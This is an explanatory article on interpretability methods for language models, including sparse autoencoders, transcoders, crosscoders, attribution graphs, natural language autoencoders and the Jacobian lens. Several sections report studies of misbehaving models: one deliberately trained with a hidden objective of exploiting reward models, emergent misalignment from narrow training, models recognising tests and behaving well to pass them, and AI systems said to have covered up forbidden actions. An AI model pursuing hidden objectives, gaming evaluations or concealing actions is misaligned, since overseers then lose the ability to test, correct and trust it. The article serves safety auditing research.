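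Discovery can tolerate poor features because of the last step of the procedure. A feature that is inactive on half the relevant text is unreliable for monitoring, but it can still lead researchers to a hypothesis, after which they no longer need the feature. Absorption and low sensitivity therefore do less harm in discovery than in monitoring. Missing features remain a problem, because a concept that the dictionary lacks will not appear among the hypotheses, and researchers get no warning that it is missing.

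The distinction fits the evidence well, but it doesn't show that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. The comparison with other methods covers finding patterns in text, which is easier to check than finding out why a language model did something. In the exchange with Marks, a DeepMind researcher compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which also group data without labels and aren't expected to find one true grouping. He thought it was unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that don't need access to a model's activations or a dictionary that takes a lot of compute to train. Peng and colleagues accept that some people may consider work on known concepts more important, and that better methods may yet make SAEs competitive there.

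### A model with a hidden objective

Discovery is well suited to auditing language models, because auditors don't know what, if anything, is wrong. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of getting high scores from the reward models that rate AI responses during training, even when this made its answers worse for users. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

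Three of the teams found it. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. The game therefore shows that SAEs can contribute to a successful audit. Unlike most demonstrations of features, it had a correct answer that the investigators did not know. It is weak evidence about how much the features contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data.

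Marks has since said that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, was a good baseline in this game. He concluded that methods without access to a model's internals can reveal more about training data than he had realised. Features could matter more to an auditor who has no training data, or whose data never mentions the problem, because that auditor would have to rely more on the model itself. The game did not test this situation.

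### Persona features

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. A model that has learned to write insecure code, for instance, may start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause by comparing feature activity before and after such training. Several features that became more active represented misaligned personas. The most important was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Turning it up made a normal model misaligned, and turning it down made a misaligned model behave better. Its activity also helped predict which models had become misaligned. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples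 restored good behaviour.

This is one of the clearest examples here of what features can add. Testing the model's answers could show that it had become malicious in general, but could not easily show that it was drawing on something it had learned from fictional villains and similar characters. Subtracting the average activations before training from those afterwards would also give a direction to steer with, but that direction would combine everything the training changed, including the insecure code itself. The dictionary separated the changes and supplied example text for each.

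The steering results show that the toxic persona feature can cause and suppress the behaviour, but not that it is the only cause. They also don't show that a feature would be the best monitor once people know about the problem and can collect examples to train a probe.

### Awareness of being tested

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, reporting its capabilities and safety tests. The September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a problem with the tests. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them.

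A model can recognise a test without saying so, so reading its answers and reasoning is not enough to tell whether it has. Anthropic's interpretability researchers used SAE features to compare the model's activations on such tests earlier and later in its training. Some of the features that had grown most were for fake or suspicious content. Nobody had to name the concept before making the comparison, so this was discovery in Peng and colleagues' sense.

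The researchers also made steering vectors for evaluation awareness from contrasting examples. When they subtracted such a vector from Sonnet 4.5's activations, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Nanda and colleagues report that SAEs did not beat these simpler vectors at suppressing the awareness, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions. The 8% rate is good evidence that the original 0% was too optimistic. However, it does not directly measure how the model acts when it believes a situation is real, because subtracting a vector can have side effects and may remove only part of the awareness.

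Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, with a linear probe, the standard tool for detecting a concept that is already known. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the probe indicated that the model recognised between 8% and 17% of cases as tests.

### Changes of priority at the laboratories

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in March 2025 that it would put less work into fundamental SAE research. Smith and colleagues wrote that their probing results alone would not have been enough to justify this decision. They had also considered other teams' failures in steering and removing knowledge, along with known faults such as absorption and low sensitivity. They were most concerned by how hard it had been to find convincing tasks where SAEs beat the alternatives. They said that SAEs were not useless, and that future work should focus on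 understanding the faults instead of further improving reconstruction at a given sparsity.

By December 2025, the same team had given up near-complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. Nanda and colleagues now judge methods by *proxy tasks*, measurable problems chosen because success would be evidence of progress towards a safety goal. They cite their own SAE work as a cautionary example. For about six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, they improved measures such as reconstruction error but learned little about whether SAEs could give an interpretable account of any activation.

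They largely agree with Peng and colleagues about the method. They call SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery" and credit them with revealing that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. For studying a concept that is already clear, they recommend building a dataset for it. They reduced their SAE work because they thought the benefits did not justify how much the field was investing.

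Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, has deprecated its SAE demonstration and developer interface, according to a February 2026 notice at the top of its November 2024 page, *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. The page had promoted features as controls that developers could adjust when prompts fell short, for example to make a model's answers more concise. The notice gives no reason for the decision. Low demand, running costs or the poor results of feature steering could each explain it, so the notice is very little evidence about dictionary learning. Cammarata published his case for reading neurons directly eight months after the notice and based it on his own experiments.

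In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a larger change at Anthropic. The team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models' thinking at other levels of detail.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what newer models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was thinking when it did so. These reasons make interpretability more urgent, but none of them involves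 dictionary learning failing a test.

Anthropic also still uses the method. In June 2026, its *Circuits Updates* included a fellowship project on *turn-averaged* SAEs, and the researchers wrote that SAEs "have become a valuable tool".

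## Other unsupervised methods for finding concepts

An SAE takes the activations at one place in a model and returns a list of feature strengths for each token. Some researchers have applied sparse dictionaries to other targets, such as the computation inside a layer, or several layers or models at once. Others have described activations in sentences, or in words from the model's vocabulary, instead of as a list of features.

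### Transcoders

It is hard to work out how a model computes something from SAE features. Suppose one feature, found before an MLP layer, responds to Polish surnames, and another, found after it, responds to surnames in general. The first affects the second through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the strength of the connection depends on the rest of the text, and a measurement on one sentence may not hold for another.

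A *transcoder* avoids this by imitating the whole MLP layer. It computes feature strengths $f_i(x)$ from the layer's input $x$, as an SAE would, but adds up its feature directions $d_i$ to predict the layer's *output*:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \Big\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - c - \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, show what this gains. If feature $i$ comes from an earlier layer than feature $j$, its direct contribution to $j$ on the same token is

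$$f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot w_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the vector that feature $j$ looks for. Only the first factor depends on the text. If $d_i \cdot w_j$ is 0.5, the earlier feature always adds half its strength to the later one's reading.

The same calculation can connect a feature to the vocabulary. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the tokens whose embeddings would activate it most were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". The feature seems to detect mainly Polish surnames, and the researchers could tell this without looking at any text that activated it.

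Transcoder features are about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. The difference is negligible, but 16 of the 38 SAE features responded to just one token, compared with 6 of the 41 transcoder features. Transcoders had a clearer advantage in later work that used automated scores. According to *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), they scored higher on average but sometimes reconstructed less accurately. Adding a *skip connection*, an extra linear map from input to output, corrected the loss of accuracy.

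A transcoder needs a component with an input and an output, whereas researchers can train an SAE directly on the residual stream, where Anthropic found the bridge feature. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) describes this as the only disadvantage of transcoders and suggests adding the layer's input back to the prediction as a simple workaround.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski reported a more serious problem. They examined 13 public transcoders and found many features that nearly duplicate a single neuron, both in what activates them and in what they output. These *neuron features* are a minority of each dictionary but account for over half of the feature activity in late layers.

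The neuron features are also more stable across training runs than the other features. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 94% of the neuron features had a close match in a second training run, compared with about 9% of the rest. With a million features, the figures were about 91% and 1%. This supports the case for reading neurons directly. Keeping only the strongest neurons, with a small trained correction, also disturbed the language model's predictions less than the transcoders did.

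Transcoders did better than neurons on narrow concepts, though. When the researchers looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase about three quarters of the time. The text that most strongly activated the best neuron almost never did. A landmark's name is a similarly narrow concept, so a dictionary may still be the better way to find it.

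### Crosscoders

Training a separate dictionary for each layer has two problems. The first is cross-layer superposition, in which a factor is spread over several MLP layers. The second is duplication, since a factor written to the residual stream may stay there for many layers, and the SAE at each one has to learn it again. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case where separate SAEs would produce 13 features for three factors.

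They propose a *crosscoder*, which learns one set of features for several layers. Each feature has a single strength per token, computed from the activations $x^\ell$ at all the layers together, but a separate direction $d_i^\ell$ for each layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \Big\lVert x^\ell - c^\ell - \sum_i f_i\,d_i^\ell \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert.$$

On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features. At large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach a given loss. But it described the whole model with far fewer active features, because it represented a feature shared across layers once instead of once per layer.

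Most of its features peaked at one layer and faded gradually before and after it. Their directions also changed considerably from layer to layer, even where the features remained strong. A method that uses the same direction for a feature at every layer, like the single dictionary that Yun and colleagues learned for BERT, would split such a feature into several.

A crosscoder can also compare two models, such as a chat model and the version before fine-tuning. If a feature's vector is long in one model and close to zero in the other, the feature appears to belong only to the first. This form of *model diffing* doesn't require researchers to guess in advance what the training changed.

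The L1 penalty can make this test misleading. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in model A and 0.15 in model B, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The penalty shrinks each strength by up to 0.2, leaving 0.8 in A and 0 in B, so a shared feature looks exclusive to A. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK to avoid this kind of error.

Features that belong to only one model are also often hard to understand. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these features tended to be polysemantic and active on many tokens. The standard design also favours shared features because they cover more of the activations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) tests one remedy as a baseline. It reserves 10% of the dictionary for features with the same direction in both models, leaving the rest free to represent the differences.

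### Attribution graphs

Each feature in a *cross-layer transcoder* reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained these transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features for Haiku.

They then ran the 18-layer model with the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP's output. With the largest dictionary, the modified model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Although the test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, this agreement is too low for the modified model to stand in for the original.

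To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the substitute by adding back its reconstruction errors and copying the original's attention patterns, so that its output matches the original's exactly. With attention fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes those that matter least. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.

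*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital to activate features that make "Austin" more likely. The graph also contains a more direct route, so the model was using both.

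The researchers tested the graph on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model no longer named one. They also replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This result is the best evidence for the Texas step, because merely damaging the model would be unlikely to make it name California's capital.

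Templeton and colleagues had found comparable steps in Claude 3 Sonnet's answer about Kobe Bryant, but their method ranked features by how much each one affected the answer. A graph also shows which features activated which others.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs also cannot explain why the model attended to one token and not another, because they take the attention patterns as given. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

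A graph can also be wrong while predicting the right answer. The sparsity penalty for a cross-layer transcoder depends on the combined length of a feature's directions. Suppose that a model computes something in two steps, in different layers. A single early feature that writes both results has a combined length of about 1.41, while two features that describe the steps accurately have a total of 2. As with absorption, one feature incurs a smaller penalty than two. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty also levels off for strong features, which reduces the single feature's penalty further. Training may therefore produce a shortcut that the model doesn't take.

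*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a small artificial model whose true steps are known. The transcoder matched the model's behaviour but replaced a chain of steps with separate one-step calculations. The evidence from real language models is preliminary and consists of cases where ordinary and cross-layer transcoders led to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. Interventions like the Sacramento test can confirm a step that appears in a graph, but a missing step is harder to detect because there is no feature to intervene on.

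### Codebooks and matrix factorisation

Two other methods also produce a set of directions but obtain it differently. In *Codebook Features* (2023), Alex Tamkin, Mohammad Taufeeque and Noah Goodman built the dictionary into the language model. At each chosen layer, the model replaces the activation with the sum of the few entries most similar to it from a fixed list, the *codebook*. They then trained the model further to predict text despite this restriction. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* describes the resulting features as highly interpretable and usable for steering.

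Each code in a codebook is either on or off, so it has no strength to interpret. Later layers receive only what the codes capture, whereas an SAE always leaves some reconstruction error. But an SAE describes the model people already use, while a codebook requires retraining the model, which may change how it works.

Or Shafran, Atticus Geiger and Mor Geva (2025) use *semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation* on MLP activations. They arrange the activations in a matrix $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to it:

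$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0.$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, made from a small group of neurons that tend to be active together, and $Y$ contains the features' strengths. In experiments on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these features steered the models better than both SAE features and the difference in means. They also show directly which neurons are involved in a concept. However, the method has no encoder, so finding the strengths on new text requires solving the fitting problem again.

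### Natural language autoencoders

With all of these methods, someone still has to work out what each direction means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) replaced the list of features with text.

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the one under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only this text and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises

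$$\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the text and AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a smaller error.

This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. Without preparation, the verbalizer produced nonsense because it had never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. After this initial training, the reconstruction explained 30–40% of the variance, rising to 60–80% after full training.

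The two models might still have developed a private code that only looks like English. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, translated them into French or shuffled their paragraphs before passing them to the reconstructor. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

In one case from an audit, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the model began to answer, and often before anything in the prompt suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. These examples are strong confirmation because they don't depend on the NLA.

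### Invented detail

NLA explanations often contain false statements. For a prompt about a man who grabs a carrot, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

Such errors did not become rarer as training went on, probably because a wrong detail can still help reconstruction. The title of the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the passage is about Korean history, which may be most of what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for this. Deleting false but related claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, and deleting true claims harmed it most, although the differences were too noisy to test individual claims.

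They recommend trusting general themes over details, and claims that recur on neighbouring tokens over those that appear once. Both rules come from claims about the input text, which anyone can check, but statements about what the model suspects or intends can't be checked in the same way. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain.

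The problem matters most for evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLA explanations indicated Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The rate also changed as expected when researchers made test prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from awareness. These results are good evidence that the explanations track something real. But in a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing tests, but not for estimating how often the model knows it is being tested.

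### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also reused the model with a hidden objective that Marks and others had built, this time with AI agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditors. To succeed, an agent had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting flaws in reward models.

Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any setting. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

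This is a real advantage, though the comparison favours the NLA in one respect. Its verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it already contained what that model had learned about reward models, whereas the SAE learned its features from general text that never mentioned the subject. Auditors could also start from a copy of the model in practice, so the comparison is a fair test of the tools but weaker evidence about which method reads an activation better. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals.

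The NLA did not help agents find more of the model's odd habits, and with a different layer its output did not mention reward models. When agents could search the part of the training data that described the flaws, searching alone worked well and adding the NLA did not improve the results. Even in the setting that suited the NLA best, at least 85% of the audits failed.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the *Jacobian lens* in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It turns an activation into words with much less computation, by estimating which words the activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

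A small change to the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ also changes the final layer's activations, on the same token and on later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of gradients that describes this effect. The researchers average it over token positions and 1,000 passages:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \quad \text{for } t' \ge t.$$

To read an activation, the method multiplies it by $J_\ell$, then applies the step the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This gives a ranked list of words. $J_\ell$ is an average because the Jacobian on a single passage would mostly reflect how the model uses a concept there, while averaging keeps the concept's general tendency to lead to a particular word.

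An older method, the *logit lens*, skips the multiplication by $J_\ell$ and treats a middle layer's activation as if it came from the last layer. The two methods agree near the end of the model, but the Jacobian lens also gives meaningful results at earlier layers. In roughly the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens's output is mostly noise.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. On a token in the middle of the copied sentence, the lens gave "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, though neither word appeared in the output. In another experiment, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens gave "Soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model said "Rugby".

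A sparse combination of the lens's word directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations, but this part has an unusually large effect on the model's answers. The researchers split the representations of various concepts into the part that the lens can express, about 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping only the first part for that of another concept brought the new word into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest.

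The basic lens also has directions only for single tokens. "Golden Gate Bridge" is presumably several tokens, so the lens might return "bridge" or "San" but would lack a single direction for the landmark, which the SAE has.

Some of the gradients in the average are very noisy. In October 2026, Anthropic described the *J++ lens*, which groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and learns how to weight the Jacobians. The weights mostly discard groups that give poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens was more reliable at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

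### Cost, output and checking

| | SAE | Natural language autoencoder | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Train a dictionary, often on billions of activations | Train two language models, partly by reinforcement learning | Average gradients over 1,000 passages |
| Work per activation | One pass through the encoder | Write about 500 tokens | Multiply by a matrix and score the vocabulary |
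| Output | Strengths of a fixed list of learned features | Free text | Ranking of a fixed list of tokens |
| Labels | Someone must write them | None needed | The tokens themselves |

NLAs need by far the most compute. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Applying an NLA to every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts to examine. An SAE or a Jacobian lens could plausibly monitor the whole transcript.

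Free text can express a combination of ideas that no list contains, such as a suspicion that a user's first language is Russian, but a fixed list is easier to test. An SAE feature is the same direction every time, so researchers can run it on millions of tokens, count its mistakes and clamp it. They can do the same with a word direction from the Jacobian lens, which also needs no separate label that might be wrong. An NLA's explanation applies to a single activation, and running the NLA again on that activation may produce different text.

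Researchers can still test an explanation by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

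Researchers can also use these methods to check one another. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. The researchers then traced an attribution graph, which contained a feature for numbers ending in 91 that was already active while the model read the question. This feature influenced the answer more strongly than the feature for the tool's result.
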